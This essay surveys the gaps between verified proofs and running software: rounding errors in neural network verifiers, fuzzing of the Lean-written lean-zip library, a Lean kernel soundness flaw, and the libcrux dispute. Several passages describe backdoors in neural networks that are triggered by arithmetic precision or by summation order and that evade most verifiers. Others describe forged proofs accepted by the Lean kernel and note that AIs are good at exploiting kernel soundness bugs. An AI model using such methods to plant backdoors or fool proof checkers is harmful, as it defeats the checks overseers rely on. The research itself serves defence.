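To analyse a program, one replaces each of its operations with an operation on descriptions of possible values, such as intervals. Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines the replacement f♯ of a function f as sound if f(x) lies in f♯([l, u]) for every x in [l, u]. If every step is sound, the final description covers everything the program can do, so whatever holds for the description holds for the program. A complete method would also approve every program that satisfies its specification. An incomplete one raises false alarms, warnings about violations that can't happen. Patrick Cousot points out on his web page *Abstract Interpretation* that complete tools for programs in general are impossible, because the problem is undecidable. But companies use analysers that raise few or no false alarms on particular kinds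 of program.

### Interval analysis by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 1 + x)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be anything in [−1, 1]. Then 1 + x lies in [0, 2], and so does h₁. By the same reasoning, h₂ lies in [0, 2]. Adding the two lower endpoints and then the two upper endpoints puts y in [0, 4]. If the specification requires y to stay below 5, the network passes, and the proof covers infinitely many inputs using only a few endpoints.

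Suppose the specification requires y ≥ 1. The analysis can't exclude y = 0, so it raises an alarm. The alarm is false because neither neuron's sum is ever negative here, so y = (1 + x) + (1 − x) = 2 for every x.

The expression x − x is the simplest example of this problem. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0. The interval domain records a range for each variable but no relations between variables, so the analysis allows the two occurrences of x to have different values. The result is sound because it contains 0, but imprecise.

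A false alarm can show where the abstraction is too coarse. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a tool tests the supposed violation on the original system. Here the violation is h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0, which no input can produce because the first requires x = −1 and the second requires x = 1. The tool discards the counterexample, makes the abstraction finer and tries again. If the violation had been real, the tool would have stopped and reported a bug.

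Splitting the inputs at 0 gives tighter bounds. For x in [−1, 0], h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [1, 2], so y lies in [1, 3]. For x in [0, 1], the two neurons swap ranges and y again lies in [1, 3]. This is now enough to prove y ≥ 1. In general, pieces of width w give bounds of [2 − w, 2 + w] on y. Proving y ≥ 1.9 therefore takes twenty pieces, and no finite number of pieces can prove that y is exactly 2.

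It is better to add the missing relation. If the abstract domain stores h₁ as the formula 1 + x and h₂ as 1 − x, the x cancels and y = 2 follows. Many analysers for neural networks, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, store linear formulas of this kind. Plain intervals are still more useful than the example suggests, because a theorem in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) implies that they are enough to verify certain kinds of robustness for suitably constructed networks.

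Abstraction does not always save work. Brenguier and colleagues got the best results on the vast majority of their benchmark circuits from a version of their tool that used no abstraction. But on a few circuits, only the version with abstraction and refinement finished.

### Refinement in reverse

Spiwack proved in *Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement* (2013) that soundness is a refinement condition of the kind described in the previous section. A sound abstract interpretation of a program is a specification that the program refines. It is also a function from descriptions to descriptions, so a computer can run it.

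Spiwack's example is a program that holds one whole number and subtracts 1 for as long as the number is positive. The abstract version records only which signs the number might have. The analysis starts with {0, +}, which covers every non-negative number. Only positive numbers enter the loop, so the description there is {+}. Subtracting 1 from a positive number gives zero or a positive number, so the description returns to {0, +}. Another pass would add nothing new, so the analysis can stop. The program exits the loop only when the number is not positive, which leaves {0}. These few steps prove that, from any non-negative starting number, the program ends at 0 if it stops.

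In abstract interpretation, an analyser starts with a program and removes detail until a machine can check it. Spiwack describes this as using refinement "somewhat backwards", since refinement ordinarily starts with a specification and adds detail until a machine can run it. The theorem relates the abstract version to one particular program, so it doesn't apply if the computer runs a different one.

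### How rounding changes a sum

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. It is robust within a distance ε of an image x if it assigns every image in that range the same class as x. A verifier treats the network as a function on real numbers, works out how it transforms the whole set of images within ε of x, and tries to prove that the same class has the highest score for all of them.

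The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, each a string of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Single precision keeps 24 digits and double precision keeps 53. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but only every second one just above it. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 falls exactly between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Double precision gives the correct answer here but makes the same error at 2⁵³.

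| Calculation, from left to right | Single precision | Double precision | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows contain the same three terms in a different order. One neuron may add up thousands of terms, and their order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the system handles at once. The order can also change from run to run when many parts of a chip work in parallel.

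Rounding can also break a property that holds for the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks apply to a neuron's output. On the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision, increasing the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

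### Certified networks that misclassify

The discrepancy is usually tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to exploit it systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They targeted MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be complete, which means it should either prove robustness or produce a counterexample.

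They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just certify it. Then they used the verifier to find an image within the permitted distance that was very close to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to that image until the running network got it wrong. They tried this with 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 were on an implementation that used a fast method with larger rounding errors, and 8 were on the most resistant implementation.

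These failures occur at the very edge of what the verifier accepts. CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose approximations leave some slack, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones the attack needed. Jia and Rinard defeated CROWN only when they could also choose the network's design and weights. They reject verifying for a slightly larger ε than needed as a fix, because nothing limits how large the discrepancy can get in a network that an attacker has designed.

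*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given the number format, hardware, libraries and order of operations. If the order varies at random, the bounds must contain every output with a non-zero probability. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier helps only with theoretical soundness, because even a perfectly precise verifier would be analyzing the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in rounded arithmetic.

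The proofs use about the simplest possible network, a sum of fixed numbers. Interval arithmetic rounds each lower end down and each upper end up, so the final interval always contains the exact sum. It also provably contains the floating-point sum computed by adding the terms in the verifier's order. If the deployed system always uses one known order and the verifier follows it, interval analysis is practically sound.

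Interval analysis can fail if the system may add numbers in any order. For example, a verifier summing 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in single precision might add the two 1s first, then add 2²⁴ to the result. Single precision represents both sums exactly, so the verifier's interval is the single number 16,777,218. A machine that starts from 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216. The interval contains the true sum but not the machine's result.

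A verifier could avoid this problem by always adding in the order that gives the lowest result, if it could find that order. Adding the largest numbers first does not always give the lowest result. For 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient general method is likely to exist. More elaborate analysers have the same problem. On a plain sum, DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ widens its intervals at every step to allow for rounding, but they can still fail to contain the result if the machine adds in a different order.

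To show that this matters in practice, they put backdoors into an MNIST classifier. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a network's answers when triggered. The trigger is usually a mark in the input, but here it was the precision or the order of addition the computer used. The classifier got 98.11% of test images right in normal operation and 0.11% once triggered. One version running under PyTorch on a graphics processor (GPU) scored 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten.

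Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A configuration detected a backdoor if it certified none of the images.

| What triggers the backdoor | Where it was triggered | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 precisions | 0 of 10 |
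| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

The four configurations that caught the harder backdoor were DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two verifiers built on them. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide enough. The last row is the weakest evidence, because no environment they tried triggered that backdoor. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since nobody can list every order a complicated system might use. The precision result doesn't depend on that argument, because an ordinary change of number format triggers the backdoor that every configuration missed.

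An attacker must control the weights to plant these backdoors. Jia and Rinard's darkened images show that an honestly trained network can fail too, but the danger for such networks looks much smaller. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that has a machine-checked proof and computes in exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. At the standard distances, no certified test image had a neighbouring image that the network classified differently.

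Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger while the certifier's calculations hardly changed. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a misclassified image within the certified distance. The altered CIFAR-10 network had 370 such false certificates, 7.9% of the total. How much this matters depends on who supplied the network. Jia and Rinard consider a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a source it doesn't trust. Such a company could accept a network that had been altered in this way.

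The matching condition from the first section explains why a better specification of the same function would not help. The backdoored classifier has the same weights whether it runs on single images or on groups of ten, so both cases are described by the same function on real numbers, but only one is acceptable. Any specification of that function would accept both or reject both, so the specification has to be written at a finer level of abstraction that includes the arithmetic.

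### Changing the network's arithmetic

One remedy is to simplify the running network by using fixed-point numbers, instead of making the proof more detailed. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of binary digits after the point, so they are evenly spaced. Unless a result is too large for the format, adding them needs no rounding and the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. Szász and colleagues mention this as a promising route to practical soundness.

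Jia and Rinard describe a related scheme that still runs on floating-point hardware. Suppose every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of 1/8. Their products, and all sums of those products, are then multiples of 1/64. If the machine's error is always less than 1/128, rounding the result to the nearest 1/64 recovers the exact answer, so the verifier and the machine agree completely. However, the network has to use coarse numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training robust networks of this kind.

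Simpler arithmetic doesn't make verification easy in general either. Complete verification of the most common networks is NP-complete even in exact arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) analyses verification in rounded arithmetic. Each binary digit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry, so an algorithm can check the calculation digit by digit. Floating-point addition has to align the two numbers first, but the paper shows that verification is still in PSPACE if the range of exponents is fixed. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly in an impractical amount of time.

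### Describing the machine in the proof

The alternative is to keep floating-point arithmetic and verify the network as it will run. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, because covering every possibility would take too much computation. An environment that always performs the same operations in the same order would help greatly, if that order was available to the verifier.

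Engineers often lack details of how a network is implemented. According to Manino and colleagues, the standard file formats for exchanging networks omit too many of them. Jia and Rinard add that switching to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip either invalidates a guarantee or requires a new analysis, and they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. A network normally passes from PyTorch through an export format to a verifier, and each conversion can change its meaning. *TorchLean* (2026) removes this source of error by defining the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it.

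Manino and colleagues tested verification at the level of program code. They wrote 912 test problems in C, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a correct verdict known in advance. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers that can reason about floating-point numbers. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. None could reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. Giving the verifiers explicit code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference. The code is the right level for checking this goal, or close to it, but these tools can't yet do the checking.

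Murray takes a cheaper course, which is to bound the rounding error instead of reproducing it. A standard result of numerical analysis says that when a computer multiplies and adds n pairs of numbers, in whatever order, the result differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴. For the sum of 1, 1 and 2²⁴, the bound comes to about 3, which is enough to cover the machine that returned a result 2 too low. It works for every order because it treats each term as if it had gone through every rounding. DeepZ allows only for the roundings along one particular order. Nobody has to find the worst order, so the suspected NP-hardness of that search is no obstacle. The cost is a looser bound.

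Murray builds this into a method that relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, an image is robust if the gap between the winning score and each other score is greater than Lε. The floating-point network has no such constant, because even two nearly identical inputs can end up a whole rounding step apart in the output. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and requires

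m − E₁ − Lε − E₂ > 0,

where m is the gap that the machine computes at the original image. Subtracting E₁, a bound on the effect of rounding there, gives the least that the exact gap could be. Moving to any other image within ε reduces the exact gap by at most Lε. Subtracting E₂, which bounds the effect of rounding anywhere in the neighbourhood, gives the least that the machine could compute at the other image. If the result is positive for every competing class, the machine gives both images the same class. A separate check makes sure that no number becomes too large for the format.

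The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and at the standard distances it certified nothing on the altered networks. On ordinary networks, its stricter checks usually reduced the share of images certified only slightly, as on MNIST, where it fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. The exception was CIFAR-10, where the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but Murray recovered about half of that loss by running a double-precision copy of the network to measure the actual rounding errors. Each image took a few milliseconds on a laptop.

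Murray also tested DeepPoly, with an allowance for single-precision rounding that was, if anything, too small. In exact arithmetic, 41.26% of CIFAR-10 images were both correctly classified and verified with DeepPoly, compared with 35.95% with Murray's method. When rounding was included, the share fell to 3.00% with DeepPoly and to 27.52% with Murray's method and the extra measurements. DeepPoly tracks each neuron in detail, which makes it precise in exact arithmetic but also makes the rounding allowances accumulate from layer to layer.

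Murray's guarantee assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately in the standard way. The theory doesn't yet cover operations that a chip fuses into one step, or code written for particular hardware. The bound holds for any order of addition, but the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one. The certifier is also an unverified Python program. The method needs a fairly precise number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often choose for speed, the allowance for rounding becomes so large that the certifier approves no images.

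## A proved compression library and the bugs found outside its proof

Rounding is not the only way a running program can depart from the mathematics in its proof. The program also depends on a compiler, a runtime library, an operating system and a processor, and it is usually used with other code that nobody has proved anything about. In early 2026, AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct. A researcher then found one fault in the software that the proved code depends on and another in the unproved code used with it.

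### The theorem

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a programmer can write a program in it and prove theorems about that program. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of every proof. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude translate zlib into Lean. Zlib is a widely used C library for data compression.

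In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports that Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, which passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then stated and proved the main properties as theorems. The last step, proving a faster version equivalent to the first, was unfinished at the time. In *Why Lean?*, the programmer chihchengliang counts about 660 AI sessions between February and April, including 4 to write the decompressor and 25 to prove it correct.

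The main theorem covers every array of bytes smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, if size(data) < 1024³.

De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of the proof, which needed some bound on the number of steps, and expects such artifacts to disappear. Chihchengliang instead describes it as a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand enormously. In a March talk in *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described the result as a proof "for every possible input", which was too strong for the theorem at the time. By June, a presentation from Lean (2026) gave a version in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem holds for any data that fits.

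The theorem is also limited to data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it guarantees nothing about how the decompressor handles a damaged or malicious file from somewhere else. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it, although the project's other theorems, about the format's codes and checksums, exclude that.

### 105 million generated inputs

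In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the researcher kirancodes had a Claude agent fuzz the library, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers against six parts of the library and also wrote 48 files by hand in the style of known attacks on zlib. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it had four inputs that crashed the program, and the researcher reported two faults.

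The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use to manage memory and read files. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, because each array has a 24-byte header. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it, and a crafted archive of only 156 bytes can give that size as 2⁶⁴ − 1. The runtime then computes

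24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23.

Every version of Lean 4 up to that time could reserve 23 bytes and then let the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, so that any excess overwrote adjacent memory. In a Lean proof, an array's length is a natural number, and adding 24 to it always makes it larger.

The second fault was in lean-zip itself. Its archive parser passed the size recorded in the archive to the read operation without comparing it with the archive's real size. A recorded size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. The standard unzip program compares the sizes first. The parser had no theorems, so no proof had failed. Trying to prove that it never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have exposed the mistake.

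The agent found no other bugs. In the C code that Lean generates from lean-zip, it found no buffer overflows, no reads outside an array and no use of memory that the program had already released. The agent, which still didn't know about the proofs, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". Kirancodes compares lean-zip with CompCert, a verified C compiler. Researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

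The theorem only partly explains this result. Lean protects memory in ordinary Lean programs whether or not anyone proves theorems about them. Fuzzing also mostly detects crashes and hangs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) points out that a program that silently returns the wrong answer can pass. The 105 million runs were therefore a hard test of memory safety but a light test of whether lean-zip returns the right data, for which the proof is better evidence.

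The report's title started an argument among programmers online. Critics objected that nobody had found a bug in anything proved in Lean. They argued that a fault in the Java runtime doesn't make a Java program wrong, and that once the Lean developers fixed their runtime, the proof would still hold unchanged. Others replied that people run the whole program, and that someone who loses money to a maliciously crafted file won't care that the fault was in the runtime, especially if they had been promised that the software was verified.

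The two sides had different levels of abstraction in mind. The critics treated lean-zip as a function from bytes to bytes, while the others treated it as a running process with limited memory. The theorem is true of the function, but someone who opens archives from strangers needs a guarantee about the process. De Moura's plan for a fully verified collection of software includes compilers and runtimes, which would bring the function and the process closer together.

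### A false proof that the kernel accepted

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proved statement to be true of the running system. For lean-zip, it includes Lean's kernel, the wording of the theorem, the compilers that turn Lean into C and C into machine code, the runtime, the operating system and the processor. A mistake in the kernel may mean the theorem itself is false, while a mistake in the runtime leaves the theorem true but may make the program behave differently from the functions the theorem describes.

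In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. Three days later a programmer traced the proof to a flaw in the kernel, and de Moura submitted a repair the same day. Brossard (2026) reported the flaw to the oss-security mailing list on 2 August in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, which demonstrates it by proving 0 = 1.

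The flaw involved projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structured value, such as the month from a date. In certain nested type definitions, the kernel didn't check that the value had the structure the projection named. The kernel also relied on hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints of expressions. An attacker who constructed two expressions with the same hash could make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another. The attacker could then prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including any safety property.

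All versions of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 had the flaw. To exploit it, an attacker needed to run code inside Lean while someone built a project, for instance by hiding the code in a library the project imports. Lean would then report that the false theorem depended on no unproved assumptions.

An honest proof is very unlikely to run into an engineered collision by accident, so the flaw gives little reason to doubt lean-zip. Brossard advises people who rely on Lean for security to recheck their proofs with the repaired kernel. The flaw is more worrying where a model searches for anything the kernel will accept. Klaus and colleagues, who used AI provers on cryptographic code, wrote in May that because of the kernel's check "AI output cannot compromise soundness". De Moura said of the forged proof that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". He had recommended cross-checking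 with independent kernels, but the forged proof passed two.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, publishes a partly verified library called libcrux. In late 2025, libcrux turned out to give wrong outputs on certain platforms without any warning. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), the security firm Symbolic Software accused Cryspen of handling that fault quietly. The firm also submitted four sets of fixes for other faults and asked whether people who work on formal verification habitually overpromise.

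Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan said that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, which the company's documentation lists. The wrong outputs came from unverified code that Bhargavan had written as a substitute for a special processor instruction. The machines used for testing never ran that code. Another bug was in an unverified wrapper. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," Bhargavan wrote.

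Bhargavan's earlier library, HACL*, followed the same pattern. It has 135,000 lines of C and assembly that a compiler generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C.

Symbolic Software answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which describes three mistakes in the part of libcrux that implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that quantum computers should not be able to break. One step of ML-KEM expands a d-bit number x by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder, so the constant to add is half of 2^d. The specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded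 down and is the right constant for the reverse step. For d = 1, zero should expand to (0 + 1)/2, which rounds down to 0, but under the specification it expands to (0 + 1664)/2 = 832.

The second mistake was also in the specification, which left out a conversion before adding two polynomials and so added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third was a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit.

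In the first two cases the actual code was right. The proofs that should have compared it with the specification never ran, because the build settings made the checker accept those modules without checking them. Cryspen's status page still listed the modules as verified. Symbolic Software also complained that Bhargavan had not addressed four of the six known vulnerabilities, five of which the firm had reported. It further complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and rejected its fixes, then later adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be patient and work constructively with a small team.

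Bhargavan's claim holds in a narrow sense, since none of the three mistakes made the code return a wrong answer. But a module isn't verified if its proof never ran. Symbolic Software also overreaches when it argues that even finished proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The code correctly returns 0 where the specification requires 832, so no proof could have shown that they match, and anyone who tried to finish one would have found the mistake.

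Two months later the firm published *The Verification Facade* (2026), which examines the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for proof. Klaus and colleagues likewise note differences between the tool's translations and Rust's real behaviour, and they used only simple functions that it translates reliably.

*Verification Theatre* (Nadim Kobeissi, 2026) gives the firm's fullest count of vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Of the thirteen, nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt real messages. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. Kobeissi attributes the difference between the two projects to how they manage such failures, through clear documentation and proofs that run automatically.

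### Proving all the layers together

The natural remedy is to verify more of the system. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that adding layers can reduce the risk of specification errors, even though each new layer seems to need its own specification, which could also be wrong.

Chlipala describes a typical stack. The top layer specifies what the application should do. The next two layers define the programming language, which the programmer and the compiler share, and the machine language, which the compiler and the processor share. The bottom layer defines the language in which engineers describe the hardware. The middle layers may be much longer than the top one, since a popular programming language can take a whole book to define, while a page may be enough to specify a small but important program.

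Suppose a C program reads the 101st item of a 100-item list. C leaves the result undefined, so the compiler may do anything, including removing safety checks later in the program. One team might prove the program correct using a definition in which such a read returns a harmless default value, while another proves the compiler correct using C's definition. Both proofs would be valid, but the system could still misbehave because the two definitions differ.

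Chlipala's solution is to carry out both proofs in one proof system and join them. In refinement calculus, let S be the application's specification, M the program as the language definition describes it, and I the program as the machine runs it. The programmer proves S ⊑ M and the compiler's author proves M ⊑ I, so S ⊑ I follows. M is only an intermediate step and does not appear in the conclusion. If the compiler's author used a different definition and proved M′ ⊑ I instead, the proof checker will reject the conclusion until someone also proves M ⊑ M′. That is impossible in the example, because M′ allows any behaviour and M doesn't.

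M can still contain mistakes, but only ones that don't affect S. The compiler's proof fails if the language definition guarantees too much, and the program's proof fails if it guarantees too little. If the definition has a wrong rule for division, but the compiler follows that rule and the program never divides, both proofs can succeed and S ⊑ I is still true. An auditor can therefore skip the middle definitions and read only the top and bottom ones.

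Chlipala has worked on two systems of this type. One switches a lightbulb on and off over the internet, and a single proof covers all its digital parts, including the processor, which runs on an FPGA like Thompson's. The other opens and closes the door of a Lego garage. Its proof covers only the software, including a cryptographic protocol that ensures nobody can operate the door without the owner's private key.

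This method would have exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime. The program above the runtime needs a buffer of n bytes whenever it tries to read n bytes, and no one could have proved that the runtime always provides one, because it doesn't when n = 2⁶⁴ − 1. The method might not have exposed the crash in the archive parser. A top theorem about compressing and decompressing data doesn't involve archives, so the parser could have stayed outside the proof.

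In a later essay, *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, Chlipala argues that such proofs also rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. For example, an internet service might add positive numbers and have the specification that its output is always positive. If an attacker could make the service run new code, that code could output zero, and the proof would have failed. A successful proof therefore excludes every method of injecting code, even though none appears in the specification. The lightbulb's specification describes only how its network protocol should work, but this is enough to guarantee that no crafted message can take over the device.

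### What the top and bottom leave out

The lightbulb's proof ends at the definition of the hardware language. Below that are the tools that turn the processor's design into a chip configuration, and the chip itself. The proof assumes that engineers have followed the design rules that prevent stray influences like those in Thompson's circuit. The garage door's proof stops a level higher, so it also assumes that the processor works. Chlipala accepts that one could keep asking what lies underneath, down to quantum mechanics, and that one has to stop somewhere.

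The proof checker also remains in the trusted base, and using one checker for every layer concentrates the risk. If the checker had a flaw like the one in Lean's kernel, a single forged lemma in the middle of the stack could "prove" the theorem at the top, and an auditor who skipped the middle would not see it.

At the top, a theorem protects only the features it mentions. Chlipala concedes that the surviving mistakes are harmless only in the "dimensions that it tracks", and that people sometimes overlook one, such as timing, which can leak secrets. Bhargavan describes this problem in libcrux. Programmers write code whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, and an optimizing compiler reintroduces the dependence. Even a compiler proved correct may do this if the proof covers only outputs, because the change doesn't affect them.

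The argument about injected code has a similar limit. It holds for an attacker who can run any code, who can therefore break any specification that forbids something. But suppose a flaw lets the attacker control only which positive number the service returns. The service could then leak a secret through its choice of numbers, as the login program did through the order of its list, and every output would still be positive. Requiring each output to be the correct sum would prevent this leak, but not leaks through timing. Chlipala expects the top specification to stay difficult to write for very capable AI systems.

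### Proofs about compiled programs

Another way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of the compiled program's instructions, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about an entire Linux process running a compiled x86 program with the standard C library built in. The two firms believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

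Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) extends the idea to 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had small test programs that feed it generated data.

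The method turns each of those test programs into a specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB. A fuzzer runs the same programs on millions of these inputs, but not all of them.

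The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs come to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. It also reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs during the work that fuzzing had missed. Nobody will read proofs that long, so confidence in them depends on the specifications, the model of the machine and Rocq's checker.

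These theorems describe the software in finer detail than lean-zip's theorem but require less of the software. A proof of this kind for the compiled lean-zip program could not have succeeded while the 156-byte archive made the runtime overflow. But a decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy these theorems. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

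Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. No proof can show that this description matches the Python people use, so the developers compared the two on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

The guarantees for the 123 libraries apply only to the 239 entry points, and other programs may call the same libraries in other ways. They hold in a model of the processor and of Linux, and they exclude programs with several threads, libraries that a program loads when it starts, and hardware faults. The proofs cover only code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. Most computers that use these libraries have other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.

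## Formal specifications written by language models

Every proof described so far starts from a formal statement that somebody had to write. People usually begin with an informal description, such as a paragraph in a bug report. Language models now translate such text into formal specifications, and often write the program and the proof too. A verifier can check the program against the specification, but it can't check the specification against the original text. In 2026 several groups built tools to test the translation.

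### What a sorting specification leaves out

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A first formal specification might require only that the output is in order: for any positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and so does one that always returns [7], because neither list has two positions to compare.

The missing clause is that the output must be a permutation of the input, containing each number as many times as the input does. For the input [3, 1, 2], infinitely many outputs satisfy the order clause and six satisfy the permutation clause, but only [1, 2, 3] satisfies both.

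Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, use a harder version of the sorting task, in which only the items at positions divisible by three get sorted. Their specification has a third clause requiring all other items to stay in place. They deliberately restrict specifications to inputs and outputs, so a specification can't mention crashes or the layout of memory. The two-clause sorting specification has the same restriction, so it doesn't distinguish a function that takes a second from one that takes a year, or from one that also sends a copy of the list to a stranger. Adding clauses about the input and output lists wouldn't help, because all these functions can return the same list.

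### Weak, vacuous and strong

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as a precondition P(x) on the input and a postcondition Q(x, y) on the input and output. Let X be the set of inputs that satisfy P, and let A(x) be the set of outputs y for which Q(x, y) is true.

- A specification is strong if X is not empty and A(x) contains exactly one output for every x in X.
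- It is weak if A(x) contains more than one output for some x in X.
- It is vacuous if X is empty.

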